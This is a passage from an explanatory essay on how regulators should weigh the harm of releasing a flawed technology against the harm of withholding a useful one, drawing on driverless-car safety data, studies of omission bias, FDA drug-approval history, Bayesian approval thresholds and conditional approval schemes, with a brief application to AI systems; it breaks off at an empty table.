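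The objection is much stronger if the risk to pedestrians rises, as it does under System B. Someone who walks everywhere then bears more risk so that people who ride can bear less. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that everyone who uses driverless cars should share the cost of the cars' accidents, through a tax or compulsory insurance. That would be fairer to injured pedestrians, but it could not compensate those who are killed.

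Compared with human drivers, System B saves 70 occupants a year but causes 10 extra pedestrian deaths, so it saves seven people for each extra death. In the example of the driver, saving five did not justify killing one. Sunstein and Vermeule cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's remark that a low threshold might permit killing one person to save ten. Saving seven for each death would not meet even that threshold if licensing System B were the same as killing pedestrians. Licensing is not the same as killing, so the extra deaths should count for less, but no theory specifies how much less. A regulator has an easier argument against System B if System A is available, because System A saves as many lives in total and makes both groups safer. The makers of System B then cannot say that saving lives requires the extra pedestrian deaths.

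### Whether people may go on driving

Opponents of parity tend to treat human driving as the neutral background and the machine as the new danger. Some philosophers instead treat the human driver as the danger. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard claim that once machines are safer, a human driver will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Bhargava and Berkey quote this claim in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, but they think Sparrow and Howard say too little to support it, and they supply their own argument.

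Their main premise is that nobody may use a means that is significantly more dangerous to others if a safer one is as easy to get, works as well and costs about the same. They argue that a stronger version of this principle explains why drunk driving is wrong. Society has tolerated the deaths from ordinary driving because it seemed impossible to get the benefits without them. Once people can get the same benefits from a safer machine, ordinary driving becomes wrong for the same reason as drunk driving, and the state may ban the sale of new ordinary cars.

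Bhargava and Berkey would count even 5% or 10% more risk to others as significant, and the gap in Waymo's figures is far larger. But their other conditions do not yet hold. Waymo runs a taxi service in parts of some cities and does not sell its cars, so someone in a village cannot use one to get to work. The argument also depends on the risk to other people, not on total deaths. Pedestrians would be in more danger from System B than from human drivers, so they could not use this argument to demand that everyone switch to it.

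Even so, the argument weakens the case for a high *k*. Anyone who gives the machine's victims more weight than the victims of human drivers has to explain why, when the main excuse for the deaths human drivers cause is that they were unavoidable.

### What people do when they choose a vaccine

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes the pair's best-known experiment on it, published in 1990. They asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill. They then asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine that people would accept.

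A parent who only wanted the child to live would accept anything below 10. Most people gave an answer well below 9. Their answers averaged about 5, and some of them would accept no risk at all. An average of 5 implies a *k* of 2, meaning that people count one death from the vaccine as being as bad as two from flu.

Refusing a vaccine with a death rate of 6 in 10,000, when going without it is more dangerous, looks like a mistake even to someone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The driver who runs someone over sacrifices one person for others, but vaccinating lowers the risk to the same child, so the parent protects nobody by refusing.

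People were much less reluctant to vaccinate when the researchers told them that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. Lin's worry that different people would die therefore seems to explain part of the reluctance. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, also found that people were more reluctant if the deaths would all occur in a "risk group", although the overall risk was the same and no test could show who was in the group. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's exception cannot justify that response, because no parent had any reason to think their own child's risk was higher.

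These were imaginary children, but *Omission bias and pertussis vaccination* found a similar pattern in real decisions. Of 103 survey respondents, 43 had refused or would refuse to vaccinate their children against whooping cough. They were more likely than the others to show omission bias on test questions, even after the researchers allowed for how dangerous each respondent thought the vaccine was.

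The effect is moderate and uncertain in size. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger for judgements of blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished.

A person's role also affects their choice. In an online study described by Scientific American, 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director who set guidelines for many patients were all more likely to choose the vaccine than those choosing for themselves. This is mildly encouraging about regulators, who also decide for others, although real officials have to fear public blame and the participants did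 not.

### How safe people want the cars to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested two explanations for why the public demands such high safety from driverless cars. People might overrate their own driving, so a slightly safer car looks worse than driving themselves. Or they might distrust a machine even when it is as safe as a human driver.

Their first survey asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. That question's scale did not let people rate their own driving as below average, so a second survey asked 896 people how they ranked among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them, though the true median must be 50%. In both surveys, people who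 rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from driverless cars.

The third study was an experiment with 1,925 people recruited online. On average, they would ride in a driverless car only if it was safer than 79% of drivers, but they required a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers had first told half of them that most people overrate themselves. This lowered that group's average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the level of safety they required of a human driver, but had no significant effect on the level they required of a driverless car.

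Overconfidence may therefore not be the main reason for the high demands, though the two are correlated. Distrust of machines would better explain the third study's results. Shariff and colleagues also point to *betrayal aversion*, a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect people. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The vaccine they rejected would have prevented 100 failures for each person it harmed.

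All three studies asked people what would persuade them to ride, in hypothetical situations. Someone who wants a very safe car before getting in can stay out of it without having to justify the choice. That does not mean they want the government to stop everyone else from riding. The studies did not ask about that, so a regulator who used the 79% figure as a licensing standard would be misreading it.

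### The charge of a double standard

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, accuses the public of demanding flawless machines while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Slotkin's main example is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Staff could not keep up with the requests, and cars stood still at junctions. A city supervisor called for a hearing, although no Waymo had crashed and nobody was hurt. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, and those deaths don't make the news.

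The comparison is unfair to human drivers. At the national death rate, 115 deaths correspond to about ten billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles in total, and human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance. A hearing was also a reasonable response to a fault that could have blocked ambulances, and holding one doesn't keep any cars off the road. Waymo's injury rates per mile, which are much lower than those of human drivers, are better evidence for Slotkin's argument.

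Slotkin also blames the slow adoption of driverless cars on people's belief that they are above-average drivers. The third study by Shariff and colleagues counts against that explanation, since correcting the belief barely changed what people demanded of the cars. Slotkin's distinction between being safe and feeling safe is more convincing, because better crash figures alone may not reassure anyone.

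One reply is that the public is entitled to a higher standard, because nobody should impose a risk on people who do not trust them. This is partly right. The first premise of the parity argument is that regulators can foresee the deaths that withholding fails to prevent, but much of what they know about driverless cars comes from the companies. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had allegedly misrepresented a crash. A regulator who cannot trust a company's reports does not know how many lives its cars would save. People who bear a risk they did not choose can also reasonably expect to see the evidence and to know who will pay if a car injures them.

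Distrust that no evidence would change is different, but it can have serious consequences that a regulator has to take into account. In polls that Shariff and colleagues cite, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the fatal Uber crash. A regulator may reasonably release cars more slowly to avoid a backlash that would keep them off the road for longer. But that is a judgement about how to save the most lives, and it gives no reason to count a death caused by a human driver as less bad.

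Doubt about the safety figures belongs in the estimate of how many people the system will kill. A regulator who also raised *k* for it would count the same doubt twice. If a system lowers everyone's risk, *k* should be 1, and any higher value looks like omission bias. Extra weight is justified only for people whose risk goes up, as it does for pedestrians under System B. Even a regulator who shared the reluctant parents' bias and set *k* at 2 for every death would license a car with Waymo's record on the streets where Waymo compiled that record.

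## How drug regulators have weighed the two errors

Even a regulator who counts every death equally has to decide how much evidence to demand. Demanding more prevents some release errors but causes more withholding errors. Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades, and researchers have tried to measure the harm from each error. Many of those researchers were arguing for one side, but their figures are still better evidence than anyone has for AI.

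### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often with missing or shortened limbs. Very few were American, because Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who handled the application, kept asking the company for more safety data. At the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and each request restarted the 60 days. President Kennedy later gave Kelsey an award for distinguished service.

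Keeping thalidomide off the market was correct, but the case is weaker evidence for strict rules than it looks. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when its harms emerged and might well have eventually approved it. The delay helped because decisive information arrived in the meantime from families in European countries where regulators had already allowed the drug.

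Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. This was an odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Two drug researchers quoted in the same article, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, think the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market.

There was still a good reason to require proof of efficacy. A drug that does nothing cannot justify any risk, and a patient who takes it may go without one that works. Useless drugs were also common. The FDA reviewed the products it had allowed between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had found about 1,050 of 3,443 ineffective.

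### The drug lag

Far fewer new drugs appeared after the law passed. Approvals averaged 50 a year in 1955–60 and 17 a year in 1965–70, according to an older Cato Institute article. By 1976 a new drug cost about $24 million to develop, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Critics called the result the *drug lag*.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, measured the lag by comparing the United States with Britain. He listed the drugs that reached either country in the decade after 1962 and found that many more had appeared first or only in Britain. He also estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that practolol could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.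 Other drugs of the same type proved safe enough and very useful, so Wardell was probably right about the lag, though practolol was an unlucky example. But a list of drugs available abroad shows what a country is missing only if those drugs prove safe and useful.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman fitted a model to the number of new drugs in America each year before 1962, based mainly on the size of the prescription market. Peltzman used it to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critics' account, the model predicted 41 a year, close to the earlier average of 40. The actual figure of 17 a year was almost 60% lower than that prediction. Peltzman then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money that patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones, and concluded that the loss was much larger than the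 saving.

The number of missing drugs is not enough to judge the law, because a law against useless drugs is supposed to reduce the number of new drugs. Peltzman therefore used sales to estimate how many of the earlier drugs had been useless, reasoning that doctors would have noticed and stopped prescribing them. Another article from the Cato Institute gives reasons to doubt this. Doctors choose the drug but neither pay for it nor take it, and without large controlled trials they learn little from experience. They rely on information from manufacturers, who have little reason to make it complete. The FDA's review of older drugs supports the objection, since it found that hundreds of products doctors were still prescribing did not work.

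Part of the fall had other causes, since fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too. The law probably delayed or prevented some valuable drugs, but Peltzman's figures do not show how many.

The recent paper *Peltzman Revisited* applies the same kind of cost-benefit test to newer decisions and finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". This is strong evidence that review speed can matter enormously in an emergency, although an ordinary new drug gains much less from being approved a few months earlier.

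### AIDS, user fees and deadlines

In October 1988, AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. A committee set up by George H. W. Bush, then vice president, largely agreed with them. In a report quoted by the Cato Institute, the committee accepted that some of the drugs might prove useless or too dangerous, but said that dying patients with no alternative "are entitled to make this choice".

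In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers. The reviewers had six months to review drugs that promised a significant improvement and twelve months for the others, shortened to ten after 1997. They had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, or the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

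Advisory Board's *FDA is approving drugs faster than ever* (2020) describes a study in the medical journal JAMA that found drug approval had sped up over four decades while the evidence behind it grew weaker. Review took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017. The share of new drugs supported by at least two main trials fell from 81% in the mid-1990s to 53% two decades later.

In 2005 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to measure both errors under the user-fee law in years of life. They estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years. Even if the law caused all the harm from drugs that the FDA reviewed under it and companies later withdrew for safety reasons, the loss would be about 56,000 years. The estimated gain is less certain than the loss because it is an economic value converted into years of life, not a count of people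 who lived longer. It would have to be too high by a factor of at least 2.5 for the loss to match or exceed the true gain.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter looked for harm in a narrower group, drugs approved just before a deadline. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to show that the deadlines affected the timing of officials' decisions. Once the six-month deadline was in force, an undecided drug was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth, with no comparable pattern before the law.

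They then followed 337 drugs approved after 1992. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so that figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval, calculated from its standard error, runs from about 1.5 to 32.

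An earlier version of this work led to a public dispute. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug evaluation director, replied that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready". The FDA also found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. If the 88 drugs had had the same rate as the others, about nine fewer drugs would have had such a problem between 1993 and 2005.

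These nine may not have been release errors. A drug that needs a stronger warning may still do far more good than harm, and then the mistake was in the label, not the approval. FDA staff had told government inspectors that they rushed to finish labels at the end of a review, which fits that explanation. Difficult applications may also take longer and so reach the deadline more often, regardless of how the deadline affects reviewers' judgement. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that were similar on paper to reduce this problem, but they could not remove it. They accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

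The two studies are compatible because a law can save many years of life by giving earlier access and still cause avoidable harm in the last weeks of each review. A regulator could keep most of the gain while allowing a short extension for reviews with an open safety question. Some of the activists later had regrets for a different reason. "We have arrived in hell," one told a journalist, saying that they had helped to release toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked.

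### Visible victims and an agency's reputation

When an approved drug harms someone, doctors can often connect the injury to the drug, particularly if the injury is as unusual as a missing limb. A patient who dies while a useful drug is under review dies of the disease, and the death certificate doesn't mention the drug. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says these patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". Viscusi and Zeckhauser think officials' wish to avoid blame adds to the omission bias they would have anyway.

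Carpenter's explanation, in the 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, is that the FDA depends on its reputation. Doctors prescribe new drugs and companies obey the agency largely because they believe it is competent and protects patients. Approving a harmful drug publicly damages that belief, and withdrawing the drug does not fully repair it. An official who waits can usually still approve the drug later. It is also hard to think of an official who became famous for approving a good drug early, the way Kelsey did for not approving a harmful one.

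If this account is right, the agency should become less cautious when delay embarrasses it, and it does. AIDS patients knew one another, knew which drugs were in trials and could protest while they were still alive. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthy patient organisations and plenty of media coverage. The deadlines had a similar effect for every disease, because anyone could see when the FDA missed one and the money was at risk immediately, whereas any harm from a hurried approval would appear years later, if at all.

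Regulators can therefore also be too quick to approve drugs. The Cato Institute (2021) notes that people judge drug regulators around the world by how many drugs they approve, a number available immediately, while side effects can take years to emerge. Companies and patient groups also lobby for approval much more often than for rejection. Regulators are likely to avoid whichever error will be noticed sooner and blamed on them, which depends partly on what the law requires them to count and publish.

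### Choosing the threshold from the losses

American drug trials normally use one standard of proof for every disease. A company must design its trial so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Trials also commonly have a 20% chance of missing a useful drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has very different consequences. Officials could instead estimate the loss from each error and set the standard to match.

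Their alternative is *Bayesian decision analysis*, which chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss. Let *p* be the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. Let *α* be the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* the chance that a useful one fails. If *c*₁ is the harm to each patient from approving a useless drug, *c*₂ the harm to each patient from rejecting a useful one, and *N* the number of patients, the expected loss after the trial is

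*N* × [(1 − *p*)*αc*₁ + *pβc*₂].

Lowering *α* raises *β* unless the trial gets bigger. A bigger trial exposes more volunteers to a drug that may be useless, and if the drug works, everyone else waits longer for it. Montazerhodjat and Lo add both harms to the sum and look for the combination of threshold and trial size that minimizes the total.

They take the harms from American data on the burden of disease, which rate each condition on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Mild anaemia is rated 0.005, and the terminal phase of cancer without medication is rated 0.519. To get *c*₂ for a disease, they add its deaths in a year to the disability among people living with it, and divide by the number of people who had it or died of it. The result is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For *c*₁ they use 0.07, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment,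 and they set *p* at one half.

The best *α* is then 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, with 1,027 patients in each half of the trial, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, with 2,414 in each half. The table shows the expected loss per 10,000 patients, calculated from their figures, at the customary threshold and at the best one, with the trial size unchanged. A death counts as 1, and the table omits harm during the trial because it is the same at both thresholds.

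| Disease and threshold | Chance of rejecting a useful drug | Loss from approving a useless drug | Loss from rejecting a useful drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, 2.5% | 19% | 9 | 680 | 689 |
| Pancreatic cancer, 27.9% | 1.2% | 98 | 44 | 142 |
| Prostate cancer, 2.5% | 0.9% | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Prostate cancer, 1.2% | 1.8% | 4 | 5 | 9 |

For pancreatic cancer, the customary threshold of 2.5% prevents a small loss but causes a very large one. The same threshold is slightly too lenient for prostate cancer, because the two harms are about equal and there are enough patients to justify a large trial, which can keep both error rates low.

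That leniency makes a difference of only 2 in 10,000, but far more people have the milder diseases. Across all patients, moving to the best threshold would avoid a loss of about 1,200 for pancreatic cancer, nearly 800 for prostate cancer, and more than 4,000 for diabetes, which has almost 24 million patients and a best threshold of 1.3%. These totals are all too high because they assume that every patient would take the drug, but they show that a release error can be serious even when it does little harm to each person.

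The rule can also be stated without *α*. Let *P* be the probability that the drug works once the trial results are in. Approving it risks a loss of (1 − *P*)*c*₁ per patient, and rejecting it risks *Pc*₂. Approval is better when

*P* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

On these figures, a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if it has more than a 9% chance of working, but should approve a prostate cancer drug only if the chance is at least about 58%.

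The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single values. The best threshold is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conclusion is the same, but the often quoted 27.9% is just above the published range for pancreatic cancer.

### How much the thresholds depend on the assumptions

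The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages. If one candidate drug in five worked, instead of one in two, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer in the same trial would fall from 28% to about 14%. The severity scores are also averages, and the score of 0.05 for prostate cancer covers men in very different positions. Most are not dying of the disease, but those with advanced disease and no remaining treatment are in much the same position as patients with pancreatic cancer.

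The model also leaves out some consequences of approving more useless drugs. With a threshold of 27.9% and even odds beforehand that a drug works, about 22% of the approved drugs for pancreatic cancer would not work, and doctors could not tell which. Insurers would pay for the useless drugs, and patients might be less willing to join trials where they might get a placebo. The model also omits a drawback of requiring more evidence. It treats the supply of candidate drugs as fixed, although expensive trials discourage companies from developing them.

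In a 2019 paper, the economist Charles Manski argued against using hypothesis testing at all to choose treatments, because it controls how often errors occur but doesn't account for how much harm each one does. Suppose a trial has a 40% chance of missing a drug that would save one patient in 100, and a 1% chance of missing a drug that would save 20 in 100. Missing the weaker drug is 40 times as likely, but the expected loss is only twice as large, at 0.4 lives per 100 patients compared with 0.2 for the stronger drug.

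Manski calls this expected loss *regret* and proposes choosing the rule whose largest regret, across all possible effects of the drug, is smallest. This method does not need a probability that the drug works, so it avoids arguments about whether *p* should be one half. But it judges each rule by its worst case, however unlikely that case is. If a company's ten similar trials have all failed, a regulator would be foolish to ignore them, and Bayesian analysis can take them into account.

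### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

The FDA already relaxes its standard for patients with few options, as the UCLA Anderson Review describes, but it does so case by case and has trouble explaining why it was more lenient with one drug than another. Its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, could make some of this reasoning explicit. The guidance lets a company propose a criterion of the form Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*, which means the probability that the drug's benefit *d* exceeds some minimum *a* must be greater than *c*.

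Companies can choose the numbers in three ways. They can set them so that a useless drug still has only a 2.5% chance of passing. They can combine earlier evidence with the trial results to calculate the probability that the drug works. If that probability is 98%, they then ask whether a 2% chance of no benefit is low enough for the disease. Or they can choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm of both approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one. The guidance allows this last calculation to reflect how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist, which is very close to what Isakov and colleagues proposed.

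The document is a draft, and even the final version would not bind the agency. Witold Więcek, a statistician, noted in a blog post that the passage on decision theory is a single generic paragraph, and found it hard to imagine anyone designing a trial from it. RAPS (2026), a professional body for regulatory staff, reports that drug companies welcomed the draft but asked for clarifications and more examples.

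In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek consider it more important that the FDA no longer insists on the fixed limit for false positives when a company brings substantial earlier evidence into the analysis. They warn that a company could use this to slip in optimistic assumptions, and want every assumption stated in advance and its effect on the result shown to readers. They also cite a review of 912 applications, which found that the FDA did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning and had approved some drugs on a second look by reinterpreting old evidence. A written loss calculation would make such changes of mind easier to spot.

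### What transfers to AI systems

The most useful lesson for AI is that the standard of proof can depend on the stakes. The rule for drugs also works for AI systems if we replace *c*₁ with the loss from a release error, *R*, and *c*₂ with the loss from a withholding error. For the invented driving system, the required probability that the moral specification is sound is again 80%.

The required probability is lower when people have no good alternative, as with pancreatic cancer. A system that reads scans in a region without radiologists should therefore face a lower standard than the same system in a hospital with ten. The required probability is higher if a faulty release would be hard to reverse.

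*R* is hard to find. Isakov and colleagues could look up the harm from a disease because researchers had asked large numbers of people to compare states of health, and the answers were similar across countries and social classes. No similar figures exist for how bad it is for a car to shift risk from passengers to pedestrians, or for a therapy model to soothe patients at the wrong moment. The Moral Machine experiment came closest to producing them, but it dealt with deaths that were certain to occur, and countries differed in the weights they gave. No data can show whether the moral loss *L* in the invented example should be 3,000 lives or 1,000, although the required probability depends heavily on *L*.

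The calculation can still be useful in reverse. Montazerhodjat and Lo asked what kind of disease would make the customary standard the best choice. With a 2.5% threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug, it would be one that affects about 17,500 people and has a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied. An AI regulator can examine its own standard the same way. In the invented example, officials who refuse to release the system until they are 95% sure of its moral specification are acting as if a serious fault in it were as bad as 12,000 deaths. If they think such a fault would be less bad than that, they are asking for too much certainty.

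## Conditional approval of drugs and how well its conditions are met

The decision rules for drugs described so far let a regulator either approve a drug or reject it. Under a third option, *conditional approval*, the regulator approves a drug on incomplete evidence, requires the company to supply the rest, and can withdraw the approval. This could reduce both errors, because patients get a promising drug years early and lose it if it turns out not to work. It requires companies to finish the studies they promised and regulators to act on the results. The United States has run such a scheme since 1992 and the European Union since 2006, so there is a long record of how often companies and regulators do this.

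### Accelerated approval in the United States

The FDA created accelerated approval in response to the AIDS protests. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), the drug has to treat a serious disease for which patients have few other options, and its maker has to show an effect on a surrogate measure. Some surrogates have strong enough evidence to support ordinary approval, such as LDL cholesterol, because lowering it reliably reduces heart disease. Accelerated approval allows weaker surrogates, which need only be "reasonably likely" to predict how patients feel, function or survive.

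For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined the main trials behind 102 accelerated approvals. Of these, 86 relied on the response rate and only one on survival.

In return for early permission, the company must do a *confirmatory study* to show whether the expected benefit is real. If the study confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into a regular one. If it doesn't, or if the company never does the study, the FDA can withdraw approval for that use. The approval has no expiry date, so a drug whose study is late stays on sale until somebody acts. In Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), which covers all diseases since 1992, manufacturers requested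 92% of withdrawals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that manufacturers usually do so because the FDA has asked them to.

The scheme depends heavily on how strictly the FDA judges the surrogate. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack a muscle protein called dystrophin, and Sarepta developed the drug Exondys 51 to make their bodies produce a shortened form of it. Senior FDA staff thought 10% of the normal level would be reasonably likely to help. The level stayed below 1% in the trials, but the FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016. Sarepta missed its deadline for the confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

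### Conditional authorisation in the European Union

The EU's conditional marketing authorisation is open to drugs for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, rare diseases and public health emergencies. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the scheme's first ten years, lists four further criteria: the drug's benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, its maker must be likely to be able to supply full clinical data, the drug must meet an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having it immediately must outweigh the risk of knowing less about it. The last criterion amounts to comparing the withholding error with the release error.

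The rules do not prescribe a particular surrogate, but the most common main outcome in the first decade was again a response rate. The bigger difference from the American scheme is that permission lasts only a year. According to *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, by Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues, a company must apply for renewal at least six months before its permission expires and report its progress on each required study. Once the company has met every obligation and the agency is satisfied with the results, the company can get a standard authorisation, valid for five years. If it fails to comply, the European Commission may change, suspend or revoke the permission.

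### What became of 46 cancer approvals

Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff of Harvard Medical School used FDA records and published trials to follow cancer drugs after accelerated approval, counting each approved use separately because one drug can treat several cancers. Their main results cover 46 uses that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, which gave the companies at least five years to finish their studies. By mid-2023, the FDA had converted 29 of these (63%) to regular approval, ten (22%) had ended in withdrawal, and seven (15%) still had unfinished studies, as Hayes (2024) reports in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits*.

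For 20 of the 46 uses, or 43%, a confirmatory study showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA converted another nine to regular approval without evidence of either, although the condition was meant to produce that evidence. Some of those nine may still help patients, because a study can miss a survival benefit if it enrolls too few patients or if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows.

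Conversion to regular approval matters because the FDA then gives up most of its power over the company. Cliff says in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that the agency afterwards finds it harder to get further studies finished or to remove the drug. The standard for conversion also seems to have weakened. Hayes reports that none of the 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020 relied on response rates, but seven of the 19 between 2021 and 2023 did. Response rates measure how often tumours shrink, so a second study that relies on them can't resolve an initial doubt about whether shrinking a tumour helps the patient.

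### Whether the answers now come sooner

*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer approvals in 1992–2013 with those in 2014–2024. The median time to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. Ronnebaum found that across all diseases the median time to full approval fell less, from 3.8 years before 2015 to 2.8 years since.

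If these figures group drugs by date of approval, part of the improvement is not real. A drug approved in 2020 can appear in figures for 2025 only if it finished within five years, so the slower ones are missing. Ronnebaum gives some idea of how much this matters. For drugs that got accelerated approval between 2021 and 2025, the median expected time to finish the required studies is 47.4 months, which is longer than the old median for conversion. That figure may leave out the fastest drugs, which have already converted, so the true change is probably in between. The rise in withdrawals is easier to believe. The FDA withdrew approval for six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 since.

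Tibau and colleagues found that drugs converted from accelerated to regular approval sooner when the confirmatory study showed longer survival, with a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 years when it did not. Drugs that carried a black-box warning from the start took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for the others. The practical lesson for patients is in the headline of a 2025 Healio article, *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'*.

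This pattern also affects how much evidence a regulator should demand at the start. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, looked at six breast cancer uses. Those that lengthened survival waited an average of 16.3 months for conversion or withdrawal, and those that did not waited 36.4 months, or 2.2 times as long. If doctors prescribe both kinds at the same rate, the useless drugs reach 2.2 times as many patients while the approval is conditional. The earlier rule for approval weighed the harm to each patient from a useless drug, *c*₁, against the harm from going without a useful one, *c*₂. With this delay, a drug should get conditional approval only if its probability of working, *P*, meets a stricter test:

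*P* > 2.2*c*₁ / (2.2*c*₁ + *c*₂).

With the figures for pancreatic cancer, 0.07 and 0.71, the required probability doubles from 9% to 18%. A regulator who can quickly identify bad drugs can therefore justify approving drugs that are less certain to work.

### Europe's record

The European Medicines Agency counted 30 conditional authorisations in the ten years to June 2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations, which took four years on average and ranged from six months to seven years. Companies had withdrawn two flu vaccines for commercial reasons, and the other 17 were still conditional. The European Commission had not revoked or suspended any.

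The agency also reported that companies generally met their deadlines. Of 57 completed obligations, only four were more than a month late. But the agency had already extended the deadline for 17 of the 57. Its figures also show that the date for complete data had slipped for 12 of the 28 drugs still on the market, in one case by nearly five years. Independent work by Banzi and colleagues, cited in *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval*, likewise found delays or discrepancies in more than a third of the EU's conditional approvals.

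Some of the changes weakened the evidence. The maker of Diacomit, a drug for a severe form of epilepsy, had to test it against a placebo in a randomised trial, but the trial ran into difficulties and the agency accepted observational data instead. Other changes were harmless or even good news. A study of whether the cancer drug Tyverb prevents tumours from spreading to the brain stopped early because too few patients had developed tumours there.

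More recent European approvals have started from weaker evidence. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 cancer drugs, nearly all of which relied on trials with no comparison group. By March 2025 more than half were still conditional, and the median time to conversion to full approval or withdrawal was 4.5 years. Four of the drugs still conditional were past their last due date listed in the study. The most overdue, by three years, was trastuzumab deruxtecan, a breast cancer drug that now has the strongest recommendation in European guidelines. A late study is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a drug is bad.

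| Source and approvals covered | Converted | Withdrawn | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
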